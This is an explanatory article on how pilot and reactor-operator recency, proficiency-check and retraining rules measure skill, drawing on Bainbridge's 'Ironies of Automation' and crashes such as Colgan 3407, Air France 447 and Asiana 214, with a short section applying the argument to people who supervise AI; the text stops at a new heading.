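# Recency and requalification rules for pilots and reactor operators, and their use as a model for work done by AI

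## What do recency and requalification rules measure?

Airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators hold licenses that they cannot use unless they keep practicing. A pilot who has made too few recent landings may not fly passengers, and a reactor operator who has worked too few recent shifts may not run the controls, however good either of them was last year. Both also go back before an examiner at set intervals for as long as they do the job. A recency rule requires that a person has done a named task a minimum number of times within a set recent period. Requalification is the nuclear industry's word for the recurring cycle of training and examination that an operator must complete to keep the license. (Airlines use the same word more narrowly, for retraining a pilot who comes back from a long absence.)

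Automation makes these rules more important. Automatic systems now do most of the routine control of an airliner or a reactor, and the human stays on duty for the rare cases those systems cannot handle. As a result, the human gets very little practice at the skills those cases require.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic statement of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which is mainly about industrial process plants but includes some examples from aircraft. A designer who regards human operators as unreliable automates everything that can be automated. The operator gets the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

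Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly from one level to another with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. Experienced operators have a fine sense of how much to adjust and when, and Bainbridge argued that this suffers most when people stop practicing. Someone who once ran the plant expertly by hand may therefore be a novice again after watching a computer run it. They have to wait to see what each adjustment does, and if the result looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or they adjusted it badly. Operators usually take over because something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual even though lack of practice has left them with less.

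Thinking skills also depend on practice. People recall quickly what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of staff would not have those skills. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now, and that knowledge soon goes out of date. Manual operators would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but an operator who must act at once on an alarm has no time to do this.

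Monitoring an automated system is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep useful attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Also, if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, it is not clear how a person could judge whether those decisions are right.

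Bainbridge's suggested remedy was to let operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift or, where that is impossible, to give them practice on a simulator. The paper's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. Bainbridge based this argument on earlier research, not a new experiment, and gave no figure for how fast skill fades, which is important for deciding how often people should practice.

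### The cockpit and the control room

Autoflight systems control an aircraft's path and speed. Airbus' *Optimum Use of Automation* (2022), a briefing note for flight crews, describes an autopilot that steers, an automatic thrust system that sets engine power, and a flight management system that holds the planned route and supplies targets to the other two. Pilots choose the targets by dialing a heading or altitude into a panel for the next few minutes, or by programming the route for the flight ahead. They then watch the instruments to check that the aircraft does what they intended. If it does not, they can press a button to disconnect the automation and fly by hand. In Smithsonian magazine's *Let George Fly the Plane*, an airline pilot describes a normal flight. The pilot's airline allows the autopilot from 200 feet after takeoff, but most colleagues fly by hand for much longer, often to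 above 18,000 feet. The autopilot then follows the stored route while the pilots set each new altitude and steer around bad weather. Most of them switch it off again for the approach and landing. Many modern airliners can land themselves, but this pilot had needed that only once, in fog at Los Angeles.

Even so, pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of total flight time, usually just takeoff and landing, according to *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airlines. The number of takeoffs and landings a pilot gets depends on the job. The pilot in Smithsonian magazine spent five years on a small turboprop with no autopilot, flying five to eight legs a day. Later, on ocean crossings with a crew of three, the same pilot often got only two takeoffs and landings in a month.

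That pilot worried about newcomers who train on highly automated jets from the start, but not much about pilots with long experience, who in the pilot's view no more forget the basics than they forget how to ride a bicycle. This agrees with Bainbridge about newcomers but not about veterans, since Bainbridge expected former experts to turn back into novices. One pilot's opinion cannot settle the matter, and people may not be good judges of their own decline.

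Work in a reactor control room is mostly watching, adjusting and following procedures. The *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses to train inspectors of American plants, describes a typical crew. One licensed operator stays at the main panels and makes routine adjustments to power, water level and pressure, while another runs tests and does other jobs that would distract from the panels. When one of the room's hundreds of alarms sounds unexpectedly, the operator silences it, reports it to the supervisor, takes any immediate action, checks other instruments to see whether the alarm is genuine, and works through the written procedure for it. The crew changes reactor power slowly and by one method at a time, with the supervisor's approval and a second licensed operator checking each action. The reactor protection system, which the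 Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes as an array of sensors, wires and relays, can shut the reactor down on its own. Operators can also order the same rapid shutdown by hand. It is usually called a trip or scram, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)*. Either way, the control rods, which stop the chain reaction, are fully in the core within seconds. The crew's work then gets harder for a while, because the fuel still gives off heat and many alarms may sound together, from which the operators must pick out the ones that point to failing safety equipment.

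Pilots and reactor operators are at risk of losing different skills. Bainbridge pointed out that some reactor failures develop within seconds, too fast for anyone to take over, so the response has to be automatic. An aircraft can't be switched off in flight, so a person or an automatic system has to keep flying it. In an emergency, a pilot may need to fly by hand immediately, while a reactor operator is more likely to need to diagnose the problem correctly after the protection system has made the most urgent response.

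### Certificate, recency, check and remedial training

A pilot or reactor operator can be called "qualified" or "current" on the basis of an initial certificate, recent practice, a periodic test or retraining, and these are evidence of different things. Two example tasks are landing an airliner by hand in a gusty crosswind, with the autopilot and automatic thrust off, and lowering a reactor's power by hand after a large pump has failed.

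An initial certificate shows that a person could once perform a task. The pilot landed to an examiner's satisfaction, perhaps fifteen years ago, and the reactor operator brought the power down in a licensing examination. The certificate is useful because it screens out people who never acquired the skill, and there may be more of them once newcomers learn on automated equipment. But it shows almost nothing about whether the person can still perform the task. Bainbridge compared this to a school subject that someone passed an examination in and has not thought about since.

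Recency rules measure whether a person has done the work lately. This is easy to check from a logbook or shift roster, but a count doesn't measure how well the person did it. Ten landings in calm air at the home airport are weak evidence that a pilot can land in a gusty crosswind. If the autopilot flew most of each approach, the pilot practiced only the end of the task. The evidence is weaker in one respect for reactor operators, because their rule counts shifts. An operator can work every required shift with the reactor at steady full power and never lower the power by hand. The shifts are still valuable because they keep the operator familiar with that particular plant and the condition of its equipment.

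A proficiency check measures quality, because an examiner judges whether the person still performs to a set standard, but it is unknown how far the result holds outside the test. The FAA warns that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. For example, if a check of a visual approach begins with the aircraft already set up for landing on the final stretch, the examiner learns little about whether the pilot can plan the descent, manage the speed and deal with air traffic control on the way there. In a reactor simulator, the difficulty is partly that operators expect something to fail. An operator who lowers the power promptly after a pump fails in the examination may react more slowly on an ordinary night shift, when nothing may have failed for months.

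Remedial training follows a lapse in recency or a failed check. A failed check means an examiner has seen that the skill is missing, whereas a lapse means only that the evidence is out of date, and a pilot returning from a long illness may land as well as ever. Retraining shows that the person has practiced again under supervision and, if it ends in a test, has reached the standard again. A returning pilot may retrain in a simulator, including in crosswinds. A lapsed reactor operator who is otherwise qualified goes through reactivation, which means working shifts under an active colleague. The reactor may run steadily throughout those shifts, so the operator can return to the controls without having lowered the power by hand. Retraining also does not establish how long the recovered skill will last, because both people go back to the same job, with the same long stretches of watching that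 may have worn the skill away.

All of this evidence is about a person's skills, but Bainbridge's argument was partly about the moment when that person has to take over from the automation. A fully qualified and current pilot may still be slow to understand what the aircraft is doing if the autopilot disconnects after the pilot has watched a steady display for three hours. A certificate can't rule out that delay, and at best it establishes that the pilot will have the skill to respond once they understand the situation.

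### The same question for work done by AI

Bainbridge wrote about people who supervise machines, and several papers extend the argument to people who supervise AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes office workers moving from producing work to checking what AI has produced, a kind of monitoring that people are bad at sustaining. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and adds that some users may never build the basic skills at all. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) likewise argues that more reliable AI systems erode the abilities people need when those systems fail.

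Suppose an insurer has let an AI system settle its claims for three years, and one weekend the system becomes unavailable. The insurer employs sixty people with the title of claims adjuster. How many of them could settle claims properly on Monday without it? Their personnel files list diplomas, job titles and years of service, but these are like initial certificates, some of them old, and don't show who can still do the work. An airline with the same question about its pilots could at least start by counting those who have flown recently and passed their latest check.

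An organization might be able to use certificates like those that pilots and reactor operators hold to count how many of its people can still do work it has given to AI. Whether this works depends partly on which evidence it counts. Of sixty adjusters who once qualified, forty might have settled a claim unaided this year, and perhaps only twenty-five might have done it well in front of an examiner. Counting people would also be a new use for the certificates. Aviation and nuclear regulators need to know whether a particular person may work today, and a rule can be good enough for that decision without giving a reliable total for a whole department.

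## Which accidents raised doubts about manual flying?

Bainbridge expected people who mostly watch automation to perform badly when they had to take over. Between 2009 and 2013, three airliners, including Air France 447, crashed after their crews lost track of the speed or mishandled the controls. When French investigators released early findings on the Air France crash, The Irish Times' *Air France pilots who crashed lacked training, report finds* predicted that the findings would strengthen the case of critics who believed automation had weakened pilots' manual skills.

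That belief is hard to test against a single crash. Lost skill is the cause only if the pilot could once do the task, lost the ability through lack of practice, and would probably have saved the aircraft with it. A pilot who never learned the task, misunderstood the automation, or was exhausted might crash in much the same way, and more hand flying on ordinary flights would not necessarily have helped.

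### Colgan Air 3407

On the night of February 12, 2009, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) traces the accident to the last minute of the flight. The autopilot was holding the aircraft level at 2,300 feet. The Q400 had no automatic thrust, so the captain set engine power by hand. The pilots had been chatting during a part of the descent when the rules forbid conversation unrelated to the flight, and the aircraft was too fast for its position. The captain cut the power almost to idle and called for the landing gear and flaps. Pilots often slow down this way, but they have to add power again once the speed is right.

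Neither pilot did. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot raised the nose to hold altitude, and a red-and-black warning band climbed the speed display. After 18 seconds the stick shaker went off, vibrating the control column to warn that the wing was close to a stall, in which it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The autopilot disconnected, as designed, and the captain was suddenly flying by hand.

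The aircraft was still at least 20 knots above its stalling speed when the warning came. The crew had set a switch that makes the warning come at a speed 15 knots higher, to allow for ice on the wings, but had chosen a landing speed for wings without ice. When investigators tried the recovery in a simulator, it took no exceptional skill. The captain should have lowered the nose and added full power, but within a second he pulled back, which stalled the wing. Another device, the stick pusher, then pushed the nose down to end the stall. He pulled against it three times, the last time with a force of 160 pounds. The first officer raised the flaps without an order from him, which reduced the lift further. The aircraft hit the ground about 27 seconds after the first warning.

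The NTSB named the captain's response to the stick shaker as the probable cause. It listed the crew's failure to monitor speed as a contributing factor, along with the conversation, the captain's management of the flight, and the airline's procedures for choosing speeds in icing conditions.

The captain probably had not lost a skill he once had. Since 1991 he had failed four FAA flight tests at the first attempt, and in 2006 he failed a recurrent check at Colgan. Each time he retrained, passed and went back to flying, and nobody at the airline looked at the whole pattern. The NTSB concluded that he had never built a good foundation in instrument flying. It did not conclude in any of its 46 findings that he had once flown well and then declined. He was also current, with 116 flying hours in the previous 90 days, but those hours are weak evidence of manual practice because he relied heavily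 on the autopilot. A colleague who had flown with him that week recalled that he used it on approaches and switched it off by 800 feet. Lack of practice may therefore have kept him from improving.

The captain's stall training had also prepared him poorly. Airline pilots at the time practiced only the approach to a stall. They knew it was coming, they were already flying by hand, and the test standard required them to lose as little altitude as possible. But once a wing has stalled, the pilot has to lower the nose and accept the loss of altitude. Neither pilot had practiced a sudden autopilot disconnection with the stall warning active. One of Colgan's examiners estimated that about 75 percent of pilots who experienced the stick pusher in the simulator tried to override it, as the captain did.

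Startle and fatigue make it harder to tell how much manual flying skill mattered in this accident. The NTSB judged the captain's movements consistent with startle and confusion. The first officer had traveled overnight from Seattle, and a colleague had seen the captain asleep in the crew room that morning. The NTSB found that fatigue probably impaired both pilots but could not determine by how much. After the accident, another Colgan crew approaching Burlington, Vermont, got the same unexpected warning with the same switch set. That captain pushed forward, applied full power and landed safely. But she was already flying by hand, so she did not have to deal with the autopilot disconnecting at the same moment.

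The NTSB asked the FAA to require pilots to practice full stalls that come as a surprise and involve the autopilot disengaging, and US training rules later added this. It also wanted airlines to give more training and oversight to pilots who repeatedly fail checks. Both measures would make sense even if good pilots had not become rusty.

### Air France 447

Air France 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people on board, before it crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009. Searchers recovered its flight recorders from the seabed almost two years later. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority (BEA), uses their data to reconstruct the flight second by second.

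The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls of the Airbus A330. Shortly after 2:10 a.m., ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a backup mode that does not prevent a stall. The aircraft was still level and needed only gentle corrections. The copilot in the right seat took over, moved his stick almost fully left and right to keep the wings level, and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed.

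The other copilot noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose a little, but not enough. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began, and it lasted 54 seconds. The copilot who was flying applied full thrust and kept pulling back on the stick. Neither man mentioned the warning. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and then fell at roughly 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up.

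The captain returned about a minute and a half after the trouble began, and within seconds the warning stopped. This was misleading, because the system discarded its measurements whenever the indicated speed fell below 60 knots. When the copilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again, as if he had made things worse. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

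According to the BEA, the speed readings failed and the copilot's inputs then upset the flight path. The crew did not connect the failure with the right procedure and never recognized the stall. The BEA's explanations included startle, the lack of a clear message that the speeds disagreed, guidance bars on the display that sometimes indicated that the pilot should raise the nose, and the absence of any training in flying by hand at high altitude.

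Both copilots met the rules on recent experience. The one who pulled the nose up had made seven landings in the previous three months, and the other had flown the outbound leg to Rio himself to get the experience he needed to keep his rating. But landings are poor preparation for hand flying at 35,000 feet, where the wing normally operates much closer to the angle at which the stall warning sounds. The BEA wrote of "the non-existence of manual flying at high altitude." The copilots had practiced stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, which were flown at about 10,000 feet and in which they expected the warning.

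For the most part, nobody had taught them this skill. That fits Bainbridge's concern about people who learn on automated equipment better than it fits the prediction that former experts turn back into novices. An internal Air France review gives some evidence of a broader weakness. It found that long-haul pilots, and pilots trained from scratch for the airline, sometimes flew poorly. The long-haul pilots may have lost skill because they make few landings, while the new pilots may never have had much. The review does not distinguish between these explanations.

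Earlier flights on which airliners lost their speed readings in cruise offer a rough comparison. The BEA found that those crews did not use the emergency maneuver either, and nearly all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. They still stayed reasonably close to their flight path, so failing to identify the fault was common and survivable. On Air France 447, unlike those flights, the copilot pulled hard on the stick and kept pulling. The BEA attributed how violently he pulled to startle and lack of training at high altitude, but it could not establish why he continued. He may have been following the guidance bars or thought the aircraft was flying too fast.

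The BEA recommended that Europe's aviation safety agency require regular exercises in flying by hand near a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. It also asked for training that truly surprises crews, because the existing exercises followed scripts that pilots knew well.

### Asiana 214

The evidence that lack of practice contributed is stronger for the crash of Asiana 214, a Boeing 777 landing at San Francisco in clear daylight on July 6, 2013. The airport's glideslope, a radio beam that shows pilots the correct angle of descent, was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent visually. The pilot flying was an experienced Airbus captain who was learning the 777 under an instructor. According to AOPA, an association of American pilots, the aircraft was slightly high 14 nautical miles from the runway. Controllers told the crew to hold 180 knots until five miles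 out, and by then the aircraft was well above the proper path.

The pilot tried to descend faster and selected an autoflight mode for changing altitude. The altitude set on the panel was above the aircraft, so the automatic thrust began to add power for a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. After that sequence of actions, the 777's automatic thrust stays switched on but stops controlling the speed. The pilot, now flying by hand, believed the automation was still controlling it.

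No one in the cockpit noticed in time that the speed was falling well below the target. At about 200 feet, the crew recognized that they were low and slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late. The aircraft struck the seawall in front of the runway. According to Flight Safety Foundation, three of the 291 passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured.

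The NTSB blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent, unintentionally deactivating automatic speed control, monitoring poorly, and delaying the decision to abandon the landing. The first contributing factor it listed was the complexity of the automatic systems, which Boeing's documents had described inadequately. In a statement carried by Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014), the board's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the crew had relied too much on systems whose interactions they did not fully understand.

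In a presentation on the accident, NTSB staff also said the pilot was experienced but "lacked critical flying skills." For example, he stopped trimming the aircraft below 170 knots. Trimming removes the force a pilot has to hold on the control column, so without it he had to pull harder as the aircraft slowed. A pilot more used to hand flying might have noticed this and checked the speed. Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The NTSB concluded that more manual flying would help them cope with changes during an approach.

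That he "lacked" these skills does not mean he had lost them. This was his first visual approach without a glideslope in a real 777, he was anxious about it, and his simulator practice had not resembled it. He had probably flown similar approaches in other aircraft earlier in his career, so some decline is plausible, but the investigation did not measure his skill at an earlier date. He also misunderstood the automatic thrust, which was a separate problem, and a pilot with excellent manual skills and the same false belief might also have neglected the speed. But a pilot who regularly sets thrust by hand has to keep checking the speed, and that habit might have exposed the mistake. Practice with only the autopilot off would do less to build that habit, because the automatic thrust would still be controlling the speed.

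The instructor, who should have been the safeguard, did not intervene in time. During his own preparation as an instructor, he had never supervised a trainee. The NTSB asked for better training in the 777's automatic thrust modes. Four of its 27 recommendations went to Asiana, including one to allow more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the 737 MAX accidents, the automation itself put the aircraft in danger. Lion Air 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was close to stalling. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave a false reading. MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off, so the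 pilots were flying by hand as it repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than twenty times before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less effectively. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. By the time of the Ethiopian accident, Boeing had told airlines how to respond, and that crew switched off the electric motor that moved the tail, as the procedure required. They then had to move the tail by turning a wheel in the cockpit. The engines were still at high power, and the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. The crew switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

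A rule requiring more recent landings would have done little to help either crew. The Ethiopian pilots might have done better if they had reduced the thrust, and practice with the trim wheel might have shown them why that mattered. But simulators of the time did not reproduce how stiff the wheel could become, so a pilot could have passed a test on the procedure without learning that it might be physically impossible to carry out.

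### What the 2013 study counted

A few well-documented crashes cannot show how often pilots have trouble flying by hand. The Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), set up by an FAA advisory committee (PARC) and a government-industry safety team (CAST), examined much more evidence. Its report, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, contains 29 findings and 18 recommendations. According to NBAA (2014), an American business aviation association, the group drew on accidents, incidents and normal operations around the world, as well as interviews with manufacturers, airlines and training organizations. A summary of the report lists the decline of pilots' knowledge and skills among its underlying concerns, along with the growing complexity of aircraft systems and operations.

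The Associated Press reported on a draft in 2011. By then the group had examined 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 voluntary reports, and data from more than 9,000 flights on which an observer sat in the cockpit. In more than 60 percent of the accidents and 30 percent of the major incidents, pilots had trouble flying by hand or made mistakes with the automated controls. These percentages combine the two problems, which call for different training, and do not separate pilots who had lost a skill from those who had never learned it.

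Such a count cannot establish that lack of practice caused the accidents. Suppose half the crews involved had hardly flown by hand in the previous month. If the same were true of half of all airline crews, this would be no evidence that practice made a difference. A fair comparison would need crews who faced similar failures and differed mainly in how much they had practiced. The 9,000 observed flights are useful because they include mistakes that did no harm, but pilots on ordinary flights very rarely have to take over suddenly in bad conditions.

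The percentages do not show a trend either. Showing one would require a similar count from an earlier period, with both counts adjusted for the number of flights. Even a rising share could mislead. If handling errors contributed to ten crashes in each of two decades, while better equipment cut crashes from other causes from thirty to five, the share involving handling errors would rise from 25 percent to 67 percent. Yet if the number of flights had not changed, pilots would be no more likely to make those errors. To link errors to practice, researchers would also need to know how much airline pilots fly by hand, and in early 2016 the FAA still had limited ability to find out.

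## What must airline pilots do to stay current?

To keep working, airline pilots in the United States and Europe must take off and land three times every 90 days and go back to an examiner or instructor at least once a year. American pilots must also practice a list of maneuvers by hand every two years. None of the main rules sets a minimum time for flying by hand. A pilot can meet the 90-day rule with less than four minutes of it, and perhaps almost none.

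### Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days

The US recency rule for airline pilots is section 121.439 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under the current text, *Pilot qualification* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), an airline may use a pilot only if the pilot has made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the preceding 90 days. The rule is the same for captains and copilots. All three takeoffs and landings can fall on one day, so a pilot who completes them on January 1 stays current until about the end of March without landing again.

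The pilot can make the required takeoffs and landings in an aircraft or in a full flight simulator that the FAA rates at Level B or higher, on a scale from A to D. The crew must operate the simulator as if on a normal flight, without using the feature that instantly moves the simulated aircraft to another position. This stops an instructor from putting the pilot back on final approach three times in a row.

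Section 121.439 does not mention hand flying. It requires only that the pilot "has made" the takeoffs and landings. Other US rules are more specific. Commuter and charter captains who carry passengers need three takeoffs and landings as "the sole manipulator of the flight controls," according to eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*. The general rule for pilots in command contains the same phrase, as CustomsMobile's *Recent flight experience*, a reprint of the regulation, shows. At the airlines, however, section 121.439 replaces the general rule, according to FLYING Magazine's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*

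The text of section 121.439 therefore doesn't exclude automatic landings. An airline or an FAA inspector may take a stricter view, but a record of three landings doesn't show whether the pilot or the autopilot made them. Even the phrase "sole manipulator" may be meant mainly to stop two pilots from both logging the same landing, although it would be odd to say someone is manipulating the controls while the autopilot lands.

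Europe's rule, FCL.060, is very similar. *FCL.060 90 days restriction*, a discussion on a pilots' internet forum, quotes it as requiring three takeoffs, approaches and landings in 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or a simulator of it. Only the clause on night flying requires the person to act as "pilot flying," and that clause exempts captains with an instrument rating, which airline captains have. Even that requirement would not guarantee manual flight, because the pilot flying is the crew member responsible for the aircraft's path and may use the autopilot.

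An American airline pilot whose currency lapses must do more to regain it than to keep it. A check pilot, who examines other pilots for the airline, must supervise three new takeoffs and landings, in the aircraft or a simulator. One takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine. One landing must follow the runway's radio beams down to the lowest height the airline is allowed to use, and one must end in a full stop. The check pilot can require more maneuvers before certifying that the pilot is proficient. This is much better evidence of skill than three ordinary landings, so for a while the airline may know more about the skill of a pilot who has just requalified than of one who stayed current.

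The rule's text does not require the lapsed pilot to fly by hand. Airlines approved to land in thick fog often use the autopilot for those landings, so an approach to the lowest permitted height could end in an automatic landing. In Europe, an airline can extend the 90 days to 120 if the pilot flies under the supervision of an instructor or examiner. A pilot who lapses there must complete a training flight.

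### How little hand flying the count requires

Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot takes off, climbs at 2,000 feet a minute and switches the autopilot on at 1,000 feet, after 30 seconds of hand flying. On the way down, the aircraft descends at 700 feet a minute and the pilot switches the autopilot off at 500 feet, which adds about 43 seconds. The total is about 73 seconds per flight, not counting time on the runway. Three such flights meet the 90-day rule with about 3 minutes and 39 seconds of hand flying, and the automatic thrust could be on throughout.

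How much a pilot flies by hand depends heavily on habit. Some pilots, like the one in Smithsonian magazine, fly by hand until they pass 18,000 feet. At a climb rate of 2,000 feet per minute, that takes nine minutes, or 27 minutes over three departures. At the other extreme, a pilot could switch on the autopilot at 200 feet, as the Smithsonian pilot's airline allows, and let it land the aircraft. Three flights would then include 18 seconds of hand flying in the air. In either case, the pilot's records would show three takeoffs and three landings.

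Most pilots fly much more than the minimum. A short-haul pilot who makes 60 flights in 90 days and is at the controls for half of them would fly by hand for about 36 minutes, at 73 seconds per flight. The last 500 feet are valuable practice, because the pilot has to judge wind, height and speed down to the runway. But all 36 minutes would come from the same two short stretches of flight, and none from cruising altitude, where the Air France 447 crew had to take over.

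### Long-haul pilots

Short-haul pilots usually make the required three takeoffs and landings in 90 days without planning for it. A twelve-hour flight has only one takeoff and one landing, which three or four pilots must share. If a crew of four shared them equally, each pilot would need twelve flights in 90 days to meet the requirement. Relief pilots, who take over while others rest, may get less than an equal share. They make up the difference in a simulator, and FLYING Magazine describes this as a routine chore for international relief pilots.

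European rules also recognize cruise relief co-pilots, who take the co-pilot's place only at cruising altitude. They don't land, so a landing count would make no sense for them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2076* (2024) instead gives them four ways to stay current, each within the preceding 90 days. They can serve on three flights in the relevant type, though they may spend all three watching the autopilot. They can also complete training that includes three simulated flights, attend the airline's normal recurrent training, or pass a proficiency check.

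The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began work on these rules after a safety recommendation from the Air France 447 investigation, according to its *Requirements for relief pilots* (2014). During the industry consultation, one respondent saw no safety benefit in checking and training relief pilots every 90 days and warned that there was not enough training capacity. *CRD 2014-25*, which collects the comments and replies, records that EASA accepted this and added more options. The objection about capacity is reasonable, since simulators and instructors are expensive. But Air France 447 got into trouble at cruising altitude, and a relief pilot, whose whole job is at that altitude, can now stay current without ever flying there by hand.

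### Proficiency checks

Both systems also require proficiency checks. Section 121.441 requires a US captain to have passed a proficiency check in the relevant type of aircraft within the preceding 12 calendar months (LegalFix, *Proficiency checks*). The captain must also have completed either a check or an approved simulator course within the preceding six months.

The schedule is looser for other pilots. Within 24 months they need either a check or a simulator course in which the crew flies a realistic trip from start to finish. Within 12 months they need either a check or any approved simulator course. Read literally, this would let a copilot meet both requirements with courses and no check, although copilots usually fly the plane on about half of an airline's flights. Under the training rules in eCFR, a check also counts as on time if the pilot takes it in the calendar month before or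 after the month it is due. Two yearly checks can therefore be about fourteen months apart.

The checks do require some manual flight. Appendix F to the airline rules lists their maneuvers, including at least one manually controlled instrument approach with an engine failed. This approach is demanding because the working engine pushes the nose to one side and the pilot has to correct for it all the way down, but it lasts only about three minutes from 2,000 feet at 700 feet a minute. The approved simulator course requires four hours at the controls, the nearest thing in these rules to a minimum time, but the autopilot can be on for much of it.

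According to the text on CustomsMobile, a check may also replace the pilot's recurrent flight training, so one session can be both the practice and the test. This saves simulator time, but the pilot might then have practiced the difficult maneuvers only while an examiner was grading them. A check can't replace the extended envelope training described below.

Captains and copilots at European airlines both take an operator proficiency check every six months, which tests how they handle normal and emergency procedures as part of a crew. They also take a yearly check to keep the type rating on their license, and airlines often combine the two checks. The EU regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026) defines a proficiency check as a "demonstration of skill" to revalidate or renew a rating. Its list of maneuvers also includes an approach flown by hand with one engine out. European copilots therefore take checks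 more often than American ones, but their rule does not set a minimum time for hand flying either.

### Extended envelope training

Section 121.423 comes closest to requiring the skills that pilots lacked in the accidents. The FAA created it in 2013, in the Federal Register's *Qualification Service and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013). "Extended envelope" means flight outside the range of speeds and attitudes that pilots normally experience. According to eCFR's *Pilots*, every airline pilot must practice the following in a simulator rated Level C or higher:

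- manually controlled slow flight
- manually controlled flight after the loss of reliable airspeed
- a manually controlled instrument departure and arrival
- recovery from an upset, meaning that the aircraft has unintentionally reached an abnormal attitude or speed
- recovery from a bounced landing
- recovery from a full stall, and from the activation of a stick pusher if the aircraft has one.

Pilots must repeat the bounced landing training within 36 calendar months and the rest of this training within 24. They also do it when they first join an airline or move to another aircraft, as CustomsMobile's *Appendix E to Part 121* shows.

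Much of this list closely matches what happened in the accidents, such as the loss of airspeed readings on Air France 447 and the stick pusher activating on Colgan 3407. A pilot who completes the training has at least encountered these situations in the type of aircraft they fly.

The rule sets no minimum time or number of repetitions, so one attempt at each maneuver could be enough if the instructor is satisfied. "Manually controlled" does not clearly mean that automatic thrust must be off. If it stays on, the practice would do little to prevent a loss of speed like the one on Asiana 214. The rule also requires "instructor-guided" experience of the stall, but the section does not require the stall to be a surprise. The FAA's *AC 120-111*, a guidance document for airlines, explains in more detail how to teach upset recovery.

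The interval between required practice sessions may be a bigger weakness. US pilots have to land every few months, which most of them do routinely, but they have to practice flying without reliable airspeed only once every two years. If rare skills fade faster than common ones, as Bainbridge's argument implies, the rare skills should have the shorter interval. The FAA may have had little choice, because pilots can practice landings on ordinary flights but need a good simulator to practice a full stall.

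### Programs that replace the fixed list

Many large US airlines use the Advanced Qualification Program, a voluntary alternative to the ordinary training and checking rules. Each airline analyzes what its pilots have to do, designs its own training and standards, and collects data on how well the pilots perform. The FAA must approve the program, and the ordinary rules still apply to anything the program doesn't specifically address.

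Pilots in the program repeat a cycle of training and evaluation. The cycle lasts up to 24 months at first, and the FAA can extend it to 36 if the airline justifies the extension. Each cycle has at least two evaluation periods, so the longest interval between evaluations is nominally about 18 months. The program must also have its own approved recency requirements.

These programs include "first look" exercises, in which pilots fly selected maneuvers at the start of a session, before practicing them. A first look measures what pilots have retained since their last session better than an ordinary check does, because an ordinary check can come after a day of training and partly measure what they learned the day before. If many pilots do badly on one maneuver, the airline can train it more often. Pilots still know the date of the session and can prepare, so a first look probably overestimates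 how they would perform on an ordinary day.

Europe's counterpart is evidence-based training. An approved airline replaces the repeated list of maneuvers with a three-year program that assesses broader competencies, including manual control of the flight path. Pilots attend at least two sessions a year. Each starts with an evaluation in a realistic scenario, and instructors then train the pilots on any weaknesses it reveals. EASA guidance links the program's topics to these competencies and to phases of flight. Some airlines run a "mixed" version, which adds evidence-based sessions but, under the definition in EUR-Lex, does not replace license proficiency checks.

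These programs can measure manual skill better than a fixed list of maneuvers can, if the airline chooses to measure it. They also make pilots at different airlines harder to compare. Pilots at US airlines that use section 121.441 have flown much the same maneuvers, but "current" may mean something different at each airline that has its own approved program.

### When the aircraft performs the takeoff

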